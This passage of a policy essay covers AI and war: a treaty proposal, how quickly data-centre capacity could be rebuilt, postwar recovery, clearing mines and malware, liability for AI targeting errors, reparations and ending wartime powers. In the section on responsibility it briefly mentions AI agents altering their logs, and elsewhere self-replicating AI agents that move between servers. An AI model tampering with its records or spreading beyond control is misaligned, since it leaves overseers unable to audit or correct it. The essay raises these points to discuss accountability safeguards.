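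Critics of MIRI's draft also worry about the power it would give governments. Two of them would have a veto over much of the world's AI, and every member would have to monitor its own researchers. MIRI replies that without a treaty a handful of people might control a superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more. This is a good answer if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, people would live with the surveillance for a long time before it protected them from anything. Baker and colleagues recommend monitoring only large clusters and requiring several parties to approve any use of an off-switch, which would reduce the danger in either case.

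In a joint programme, countries would do the most advanced work together and ban it everywhere else, so any other large project would be a clear breach. Members would also share the benefits without relying on a winner's generosity, which was the difficulty with sharing the prize in Tan's model. The closest precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear work. It failed largely because the Soviet Union wanted atomic weapons banned before it accepted controls, while the United States wanted the controls in place before it gave up its bombs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests a more modest international AI agency that would set standards, share benefits and carry out inspections.

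A joint programme would put the most powerful systems in one place, where the host country might seize them. Visiting scientists could take the programme's methods home, or copy the weights, and continue the work in secret. Former enemies would therefore need a lot of trust to start one, and they would have very little just after a war. MIRI mentions a globally monitored development project only as a possible condition for lifting its proposed ban, and it thinks lifting the ban might be decades away.

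## How fast could computing capacity be rebuilt?

A settlement that depends on one side's weakness lasts only until that side rebuilds. If a war wrecked most of Velm's data centres, its recovery time would depend on what counts as recovery. Velm might restore its data and model weights within hours if copies survived, and its online services within weeks. Replacing the equipment would probably take years, and even then Velm might not regain its place among the leading AI powers.

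Services return quickly because they don't need their original machines. Engineers can move them to other sites, rent servers abroad and shut down less important work to make room. Yandex, for example, had its key services back about three weeks after the strikes of October 2026.

How quickly Velm could recover data and model weights depends on whether a copy exists. If a model's weights fill 2 terabytes, Velm could download a backup in under half an hour over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second. Without a backup, it would have to train the model again, which could take months on a cluster as large as the one it had lost. It could never recreate some data, such as hospital records.

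New equipment takes longer because somebody has to make it, deliver it and connect it to the grid. Regaining a place at the frontier is even harder because rivals keep building.

### How much time does a loss cost?

Suppose that Velm's computing capacity doubles every D months and that the war destroys a fraction f of it. If the surviving capacity keeps growing at the old rate, Velm returns to its pre-war level after

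D × log₂(1/(1 − f)) months.

If capacity doubles every 10 months (D = 10), Velm would need one doubling, or 10 months, to rebuild after losing half its capacity. After losing 90%, it would need about 3.3 doublings, or 33 months. An undamaged rival that started level with Velm and grew at the same rate would stay ahead by the same 10 or 33 months.

This formula assumes that a smaller industry adds fewer chips, as it might if income from the surviving data centres pays for new ones. But if Velm's suppliers are abroad and unharmed, they might still deliver everything Velm would have bought without the war. Velm would then recover once the deliveries add up to what it lost, which takes D × log₂(1 + f) months. That is about 6 months if Velm lost half its computing capacity and about 9 if it lost 90%.

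Current estimates put growth somewhat above the rate in this invented example. Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of the major designers' AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. It also finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing at that slower rate, growth in the total will eventually slow to about 2.5-fold a year too.

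| Growth rate | Doubling time | Half lost, growth from what survives | 90% lost, growth from what survives | 90% lost, deliveries as planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 10 months | 10 months | 33 months | 9 months |
| Total capacity since 2022 | 7 months | 7 months | 23 months | 6 months |
| Quarterly additions since 2024 | 9 months | 9 months | 30 months | 8 months |

After a 90% loss, recovery takes two to three years under one assumption and well under a year under the other. Access to new chips may therefore matter more to Velm than how many chips survived the war.

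An embargo could lengthen rebuilding from months to years. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Velm had 10 units of capacity, lost 5 and receives 8 a year. It would replace the lost units in 7.5 months. If an embargo cut deliveries to 0.5 a year, replacing them would take 10 years. Chips also fail, so recovery would take even longer. If a tenth of Velm's 5 surviving units broke down each year, the deliveries would only replace the failures and Velm would never recover.

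Velm's normal deliveries would be larger at recent growth rates. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If Velm kept pace, it would add 20 units to its 10 in a year and could replace 5 in three months. An embargo would have to stop 97.5% of those deliveries to hold Velm to 0.5 units a year.

Few embargoes are that tight. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, trade records for 2024 and 2025 are consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that would be about 100,000 H100s, which is plenty for a secret project but too few to rebuild a national industry. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates in *AI chips* that Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A country with its own chip factories, such as China, would depend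 less on smuggling if the factories survived and could still get foreign parts.

### What would hold up the work?

The formulas treat capacity as a single quantity, but a data centre needs many things at once. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation for the International Energy Agency (IEA), names six bottlenecks. Four concern electricity (gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines), and the other two are memory and the advanced packaging of chips.

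Reuters' *US power companies scramble to secure equipment as surging data center demand* (2026) gives recent American waiting times for electrical equipment, mostly from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. *The IEA Weighs in*, by currentclimatedp, reports the IEA's figures for turbines and memory. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports the range of construction times that Epoch AI found at very large sites. Epoch AI has also estimated how long chips take to make and how long a finished building takes to begin operating.

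| What the owner needs | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Processors, from manufacture to shipment | About 16 weeks, including about 8 from packaging | Epoch AI |
| High-end memory | 1–2 years | currentclimatedp |
| Large substation transformers | More than 3 years | Reuters |
| Transformers that connect power stations to the grid | More than 160 weeks | Reuters |
| High-voltage circuit breakers | 125 weeks | Reuters |
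| Gas turbines | 5 years | currentclimatedp |
| Construction, from groundbreaking to operation | Just over 1 year to 3.6 years | GlobeSt |
| Fitting out, from finished roof to first operation | About 150 days, if power and cooling equipment is ready | Epoch AI |

Velm could order all of this on the same day, so the rebuild would take as long as the slowest item. If it needed new substation transformers, it would wait more than three years for them, however quickly it built the halls. If the old transformers survived, the timing would depend on how long memory or construction took. A large transformer costs millions of dollars, while the chips that depend on it can cost billions, so keeping a few spares would be a cheap precaution.

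The table's 16 weeks for chips leave out the wait before the factory starts making them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes all three memory makers as effectively sold out, with the shortage expected to last through 2027. Velm would have to outbid Nvidia and the other big designers or wait behind them. If the war had also wrecked Taiwan's chip factories, Velm would first have to wait for somebody to replace them.

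Velm couldn't put new AI chips into most of the ordinary data centres that had survived, because those can't carry away enough heat. According to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a single advanced rack gives off as much heat as 30 household gas boilers. Such a rack can also weigh more than a pick-up truck, so the floor might not hold it.

A large advantage of rebuilding on the old site is that the owner still has permission to draw power from the grid, even if the substation was destroyed, and can use any lines still standing. New sites often have to wait for a grid connection. IEA analysis suggests that grid constraints could delay about a fifth of the data-centre capacity planned worldwide by 2030. However, the enemy already knows where the old site is.

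Skilled labour is the input whose timing is hardest to predict. An American electrician's apprenticeship takes four or five years, and electricians would also be needed to repair homes, hospitals and railways.

A government could shorten some of these waits by taking equipment from other projects. Reuters cites a forecast that American data-centre capacity will grow from about 24 gigawatts to 110 gigawatts in 2030, or by roughly 20 gigawatts a year. At that pace, one destroyed gigawatt equals less than three weeks of planned construction. The United States could therefore replace a single site fairly quickly by delaying others, but a country with only one large site would not have this option. A war with China would, however, cut off some of America's suppliers. A utility in Roseville, California, told Reuters that about three-quarters of the bids it now gets for transformers come from abroad,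 including from China and South Korea.

### Catching up with a moving frontier

Suppose Velm had the world's largest AI data centre and lost it on the last day of the war. Quartz (2026) reports that xAI aimed to bring its Colossus 2 site in Memphis to a gigawatt in 12 months, the fastest projected build among the first five sites of that size. If Velm restored exactly the capacity it had lost in the same time, it still wouldn't have the largest site. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the record would more than triple while Velm rebuilt, and would be about 35 times as high if rebuilding took three years.

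The record may not keep growing so fast, given the shortages of memory and electrical equipment. Velm would also install newer chips, which would do more computing with the same power. Better training methods would reduce the amount of computation it needed. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, as in the estimate MIRI cites, then after three years Velm could match its best pre-war model with about a twenty-seventh of the original computation. It would probably be able to build models as good as its pre-war ones long before it regained its pre-war rank.

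Most countries never had a leading position in AI computing to regain. According to Epoch AI's import data, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Electricity needs will probably keep the number of leading countries small. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projects that American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of American generating capacity and 2.5% of China's, but about half of France's and 90% of Britain's. Britain could rebuild a few large sites after a war, but it couldn't build an industry of that size without first building many power stations.

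Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated how war would affect progress towards AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, though their forecast is now mostly of historical interest. If the world was otherwise on course to build such AI by 2042, they put the chance of a severe war by then at 40%, and the chance that such a war would delay the AI past 2042 at about 75%. This gives a 30% chance of missing the date because of war, but doesn't measure the length of the delay. They assumed that the AI would otherwise arrive close to the deadline, when even a short delay could matter, and advised readers who expected it within five or ten years to lower the estimate.

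Their main reason was that TSMC then made all the advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. That concentration is still a serious weakness. But a stock of computing power that grows 3.3-fold a year is about 36 times as large after three years, so a war that stopped the supply of new chips today would leave far more in use than it would have in 2023.

### Preparing before a war

Copying is the cheapest protection. If each of three copies has a 10% chance of being lost, and the risks are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.1%. Copies in the same region share risks. In the UAE, for example, drones disabled two of Amazon's three data-centre zones at once.

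Extra copies of model weights also give thieves more targets. If each copy has an independent 2% chance of being stolen, ten copies bring the chance of at least one theft to about 18%. Velm could encrypt the copies and split the key into, say, five pieces, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Any three pieces can rebuild the key, but two reveal nothing about it. If a different person held each piece, Velm could lose two of them and still decrypt the weights.

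Spare capacity keeps services running, and it costs less when there are many sites. Velm would need three times its normal capacity to carry its full load after losing two of three equal sites, but only 25% more than normal after losing two of ten. Training is harder to disperse because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, and long distances slow those exchanges. The industry is still building ever-larger single sites, and few are remote. By Kauf's count, 19 of the 21 large American sites now being built are within 65 kilometres of a city with at least 100,000 inhabitants.

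Ukraine moved much of its state data abroad. Its laws had kept many government records on servers inside the country until 17 February 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, when parliament allowed agencies to use commercial cloud services. Amazon then sent suitcase-sized storage devices into Ukraine through Poland, and by that summer it had helped to move more than 10 petabytes of data. PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, moved its operations from about 3,500 servers in less than 45 days. The decision soon proved useful, because a Russian missile hit a government data centre early in the war, according to Microsoft.

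Estonia prepared in peacetime by signing an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 to keep copies of important state databases in a secure data centre there. This "data embassy" has legal protections like those of a diplomatic mission, so Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission. The agreement binds only Luxembourg, and another country could still attack the building.

A data embassy could store model weights as easily as a land register, but running the models for a whole country would take far more computing capacity. Ukraine could rent ordinary servers across Europe because plenty were available. A frontier developer driven from its home country would need hundreds of thousands of AI chips and a host country willing to become a target.

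### How bombed countries recovered

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which studied the effects of Allied bombing in the Second World War, found that German arms production kept rising until mid-1944 despite heavy raids. When bombers hit the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt in 1943, Germany used up its stocks, redesigned machines to need fewer bearings and dispersed production. The survey found that the attacks had no measurable effect on essential war production.

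Attacks on synthetic fuel plants worked much better. Output fell from an average of 316,000 tons a month when the main attacks began, in the spring of 1944, to 17,000 tons in September. The Germans kept repairing the plant at Leuna, but the Allies attacked it 22 times and held it to an average of 9% of capacity. Large AI sites resemble Leuna more than the ball-bearing industry, because they are few, fixed and hard to replace with anything else. The lead times above would therefore be a poor guide to recovery while an enemy could still strike.

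Donald Davis and David Weinstein studied 114 Japanese cities in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002). Most of those devastated by bombing in the Second World War returned to their former place in the ranking of city sizes within about 15 years, and even Hiroshima was back on its pre-war growth path by about 1975. In *The War Ledger* (1980), A.F.K. Organski and Jacek Kugler found a similar pattern for countries, which they called the "phoenix factor". The great powers that lost the world wars took roughly 15 to 20 years to return to where their pre-war growth would have put them, and in that time they caught up with the winners.

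Neither result transfers easily to AI. Davis and Weinstein compared Japanese cities with one another, so their work can't show how long Japan needed to catch up with other countries. Organski and Kugler had only a handful of defeated powers to study. West Germany and Japan recovered with American aid and protection and access to foreign markets, while a country that lost a war over AI might face an embargo and inspectors.

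AI also changes faster than postwar industry did. Fifteen years is longer than large language models have existed. A country that rebuilt its steel mills in the 1950s could sell steel for decades, and its new mills were often better than the winners' old ones. A country that rebuilt its data centres with the newest chips would gain less of an advantage, because AI companies replace their chips every few years anyway. Germany and Japan could also make much of their own industrial machinery, whereas almost every country now depends on a few foreign companies for advanced chips and memory.

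AI should be easier to recover in one respect. Knowledge made much of the post-war growth possible, and a country can now restore much of that knowledge from a backup or download it as an open-weight model. But the phoenix factor also depended on the losers growing faster than the winners for many years. If advanced AI raised the winner's growth to 30% a year, as in the earlier example, the loser would need to grow even faster to catch up, and with fewer chips.

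## What would a society need after the war?

Most people in Velm would need clean water, electricity and their wages long before they needed a new frontier model. No country has yet had to recover from a war over AI, so the evidence comes from Ukraine, Iraq and older wars, and any conclusion drawn from them about AI is an inference.

Ukraine gives a sense of how much a society might need. UNDP's *Updated Ukraine Recovery and Reconstruction Needs Assessment Released* (2026) puts the cost of recovery at almost $588 billion over ten years. United Nations in Ukraine's *World Bank, United Nations and the European Union issues Rapid Damage* reports that the war had done $195.1 billion of damage by the end of 2025, with housing, transport and energy worst hit. Socioeconomic losses were more than three times as large, at $666.7 billion. A war fought mainly against computer networks would probably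 do less physical damage, but people could still lose their incomes.

### What to restore first

A society would need electricity first because nearly everything else depends on it. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, mobile networks failed as their backup batteries ran down, and many shops could take only cash. Engineers had restored most of the supply by the next morning. Repairs after a war take far longer, and the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026) expects to need $90.6 billion over ten years to rebuild and modernise the country's energy sector.

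Communications come next, since repair crews and ambulances can't coordinate without them. Working payment systems let people buy food and let the government pay the crews. Hospitals can't wait for communications or payments to be restored, so they should get the first electricity, water and generator fuel.

Officials would need public records to tell who is owed a pension or who owns a house. In December 2024 a cyberattack, which Ukraine blamed on Russia, disabled many Ukrainian state registers. Officials recorded births and marriages on paper, property sales stalled, and the registers took about a month to restore fully.

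Courts, tax offices and schools can then resume normal work, and the wider economy depends on them. A bank won't lend against a house, for example, if no court can settle who owns it.

### Depending on a foreign supplier

Dependence on AI could change this order. Suppose Velm's grid operator uses a foreign AI service to balance supply and demand, and has let go of the staff who used to do it. Restoring the link to that service then becomes as urgent as repairing the substations. A hospital that uses AI only to draft letters can wait longer to get it back. The urgency depends on whether people can still do the job without the software, which Velm could test before a war.

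The supplier might also refuse to reconnect Velm. In July 2025, days after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, a partly Russian-owned oil refiner in India, Microsoft cut off the company's email and other services. Nayara went to court, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later. A defeated country under sanctions might have no court in which to challenge a supplier's refusal.

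The price of reconnection depends on Velm's alternatives. Suppose a year of the service is worth 100 to Velm. If the only alternative is to ration electricity by hand, which is worth 20, the company can charge up to 80. If Velm could instead run an open-weight model on its own servers, worth 70 after costs, the company could charge no more than 30. A mediocre substitute would therefore save Velm money even if Velm never used it. The company might also ask for a long contract or access to public data, so Velm should insist on short contracts and the right to take its data elsewhere.

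Governments that license chip exports would have similar bargaining power, as would donors. Five donors provided 62% of the world's funding for mine clearance in 2025, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Ukraine received 28% of the total, while funding for Iraq, Afghanistan and Colombia fell. A country with less powerful allies might wait much longer for help.

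### Clearing explosives

Leftover weapons can make going home dangerous. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020. In Syria, casualties rose by more than half, to 1,602, as people returned after the fall of the Assad government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

About 132,000 square kilometres of Ukraine may be contaminated, and the military cleared 1,347 hectares in September (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine demines over 1,300 hectares in September*). At that rate the military alone would need more than 800 years to clear it all, but other organisations also clear land, and surveys can show that much of the suspected land is safe. The Swiss demining charity FSD has surveyed about 134 square kilometres of Ukraine since June 2022 and cleared about 6 (FSD, 2026). By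 April 2026 the country had returned 40,700 square kilometres to use (UNN, *This year, Ukraine plans to demine almost 10,000 more hectares*). Clearing land is expensive, at about 61,000 hryvnias (roughly $1,400) a hectare, based on figures in UA.News' *More than 20,000 hectares of farmland have been cleared of mines*.

Drones have already made clearing unexploded weapons harder. UNMAS, the UN's mine action service, describes drones that crash or get tangled with their explosives intact and may explode if someone moves them. Autonomous weapons could be worse, because a drone that is still switched on might move after its owner records its position, or attack the person sent to disarm it.

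Timers that make abandoned drones destroy or disable themselves would help. Under a 1996 protocol on mines, no more than 10% of the anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. If Arden left behind 10,000 drones that met this standard, up to 1,000 could remain, and up to ten of those could still be active. Deminers wouldn't know which ones, so they would have to treat all 1,000 as live.

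### Who has to clean up?

The mine rule belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts especially harmful weapons. Maresca explains that wars leave behind at least as many other munitions as mines. Governments therefore added Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003.

Under the protocol, whoever controls the land after the fighting must mark and clear explosive remnants. If another party to the conflict fired the weapons, it must help with money, equipment or experts "where feasible". Each party must also, as far as practicable, record what it used and where, and hand over that information. According to United Nations minutes, a speaker at a 2006 conference described this as the polluter-pays principle. However, the words "where feasible" leave the polluter plenty of room to refuse. For remnants older than the protocol, a country has only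 a right to ask for help.

| What is left behind | Does Protocol V cover it? |
|---|---|
| A shell or drone warhead that failed to explode | Yes |
| An abandoned store of armed drones | Yes |
| Landmines | No, but other treaties do |
| A working drone waiting to attack whoever comes near | Probably not; it is closer to a mine |
| Malicious code and runaway AI agents | No |

A similar protocol for code could require states to disclose what they had released and help remove it. But states may abandon such duties when they face a new threat. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they fear Russia.

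### Clearing malicious code

Malicious code is easier to clear than mines in one way, because a single command can sometimes remove it from thousands of machines. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over an abandoned server that had controlled PlugX, malware that American officials link to hackers working for China. Tens of thousands of infected computers were still contacting the server every day. Sekoia found that PlugX would delete itself on command, and by January 2025 the FBI had used the command to remove it from about 4,200 American computers.

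The command couldn't reach machines that were switched off or disconnected. An old backup can also reinfect a clean computer, whereas a cleared field normally stays clear. Velm might therefore have to rebuild its most important systems from copies made before the attack, losing anything saved since. AI agents that could rewrite themselves or move between servers would probably be harder to remove than PlugX, and might have no delete command.

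### People with dangerous skills

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its unpaid weapons scientists would work for countries such as Iran or North Korea. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994. A sister centre opened in Kyiv the following year. Scientists proposed civilian projects, foreign governments chose which to fund, and the Moscow centre paid much of the money directly to the scientists. It eventually supported tens of thousands of them.

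Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, but those who had received Western grants were less likely to say so. This is encouraging, but the survey recorded only what scientists said they would do, and those who won grants may have differed from the rest in other ways. Such programmes can also fund people they weren't meant for. In 2007 American government auditors found that more than half of the scientists in the projects they reviewed under a separate US programme hadn't claimed any weapons experience. Russia left the Moscow centre in 2015, and the centre's headquarters moved to Kazakhstan.

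The American occupation authorities in Iraq did nearly the opposite in May 2003, when they dissolved the army and left several hundred thousand armed and trained men without jobs. A month later, after angry protests, they announced payments to most former soldiers. Some former officers joined the insurgency, and a few later helped to lead Islamic State. Paul Bremer, who ran the occupation, argued that the army had already dissolved itself when its soldiers went home. That is largely true, but he could have called them back or paid them sooner. Historians can't easily separate the effects of dissolving the army from those of purging members of the ruling party at the same time.

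Velm's drone crews and military hackers might resemble the Iraqi soldiers, and prompt pay could keep many of them out of crime or another army. Its best AI researchers would be harder to keep. Modest grants helped a lot in Russia in the 1990s because salaries there had collapsed, but foreign companies could offer AI researchers far more than any such centre. Computing time, interesting civilian problems and freedom to publish might appeal to them more than the pay.

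### Who is responsible when software chose the target?

Suppose an Arden missile kills 40 people in a clinic in Velm. Arden says its software mistook the clinic for a barracks, and an officer approved the target in 20 seconds.

A commander who knew the target was a clinic, or knew that the software couldn't tell clinics from military targets, could face prosecution. A commander who trusted the software would be a harder case. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, commanders can be guilty of their forces' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. But software can't commit a crime, so prosecutors would probably have to prove what people knew about its faults.

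Arden itself is easier to hold responsible. Additional Protocol I makes a state answerable for everything its armed forces do, and the members of the weapons convention agreed in 2019 that accountability can't be transferred to machines. Velm would still have to show that the attack broke the law, and it might not have if it resulted from a reasonable mistake.

The developer's legal position depends on what it knew and what it told its customer. In 1946 a British military court sentenced two businessmen to death for supplying poison gas that they knew the SS was using to kill people. By contrast, a 1988 US Supreme Court decision often protects a manufacturer that followed the government's specifications and disclosed the dangers it knew about. By analogy, a developer that hid test results showing its model confused clinics with barracks would have a weak defence.

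To decide among these explanations, investigators would need the images the software received, its instructions, the options it showed the officer and how long the officer looked at them. They would also need the exact version of the model, because an updated one might not make the same mistake. Arden could alter its logs after the attack, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. One safeguard would be to send a neutral body a digital fingerprint of the logs every day. The fingerprint would not reveal their contents, but it would not match the logs if anyone changed them later.

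### Who pays the victims?

The Register of Damage for Ukraine began accepting claims in April 2024. It now covers 43 kinds of harm, from torture to environmental damage, and by 30 September 2026 it had received 195,000 claims and entered more than 65,000 of them in the register, according to UNN's *The International Register of Damage has opened all 43 categories of claims*. By November it had received 210,000, according to Cunningham's *Ukrainians counting the cost of war* (2026).

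Mayer Brown's *International Claims Commission To Be Established For Ukraine Reparations* (2026) explains that a separate commission, not the compensation register, will judge claims once 25 countries or regional organisations have ratified its founding convention and it has enough money to start. Interfax-Ukraine's *Special Tribunal on Russian aggression needs 6 more ratifications to launch* reports that the convention still needs 13 more ratifications. Nobody has settled who will pay. Kyiv Independent's *Europe's compensation register for Russia's victims in Ukraine now fully operational* notes that some European parliamentarians want to use about €200 billion of frozen Russian assets, but governments are considering other uses for that money.

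Two features of the international claims process for Ukraine would suit a war involving AI. People can record their losses while the evidence is fresh, years before anyone pays. Claimants also qualify if Russia's internationally wrongful acts caused harm in Ukraine, according to Crowell & Moring's *The International Claims Commission For Ukraine (ICCU)* (2026). If a drone destroyed a family's home, the family therefore shouldn't need to prove whether a pilot or a program chose the target.

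This works because the countries behind the register agree that Russia started the war unlawfully. If Arden sabotaged a training run and Velm mistook it for an invasion, each would probably blame the other. A fund that paid civilians before the governments agreed on who owed the money would help, but somebody would have to lend it the money. After the Gulf War, a UN commission paid about $52 billion to victims of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, mostly from Iraqi oil revenue. The Security Council could impose those payments on Iraq, but it couldn't impose them on the United States or China because either would veto them.

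### Giving up wartime powers

Britain introduced identity cards in September 1939 to help with conscription, rationing and security, and kept them after the war. In December 1950 a motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his card to a policeman. The courts upheld his conviction, but the Lord Chief Justice criticised the use of a wartime law for everyday policing. A new government scrapped the cards in February 1952, nearly seven years after the war in Europe ended.

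The United States kept a less visible power for much longer. During the war, telegraph companies gave military censors access to international telegrams. In August 1945 army intelligence persuaded three of the companies to continue in secret, and the National Security Agency later took over the programme, known as Shamrock. It ended in May 1975, while congressional investigators were looking into it.

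Willcock could challenge the cards because everyone had to carry one, whereas Americans didn't know about Shamrock and so couldn't object to it. Wartime AI surveillance would probably be more like Shamrock, since people rarely know when software is reading their messages. Deleting the messages after the war might not be enough either, because a model trained on them could retain some of their contents.

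A law could make each power expire on a fixed date unless legislators voted to renew it, and let outside auditors see which data and models the government held. The same rule should cover orders that give the government control over companies, such as President Putin's order to reserve 10% of commercial data-centre capacity. Secret arrangements like Shamrock could still escape it, so companies involved in them would need legal protection for reporting them.

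A government would have to keep some wartime powers after the fighting ended. For example, officials would need legal authority to access private computers and remove malicious code. The FBI's removal of the PlugX malware suggests one way to limit that power. Judges approved the operation through a series of warrants, the last of which expired on 3 January 2025.
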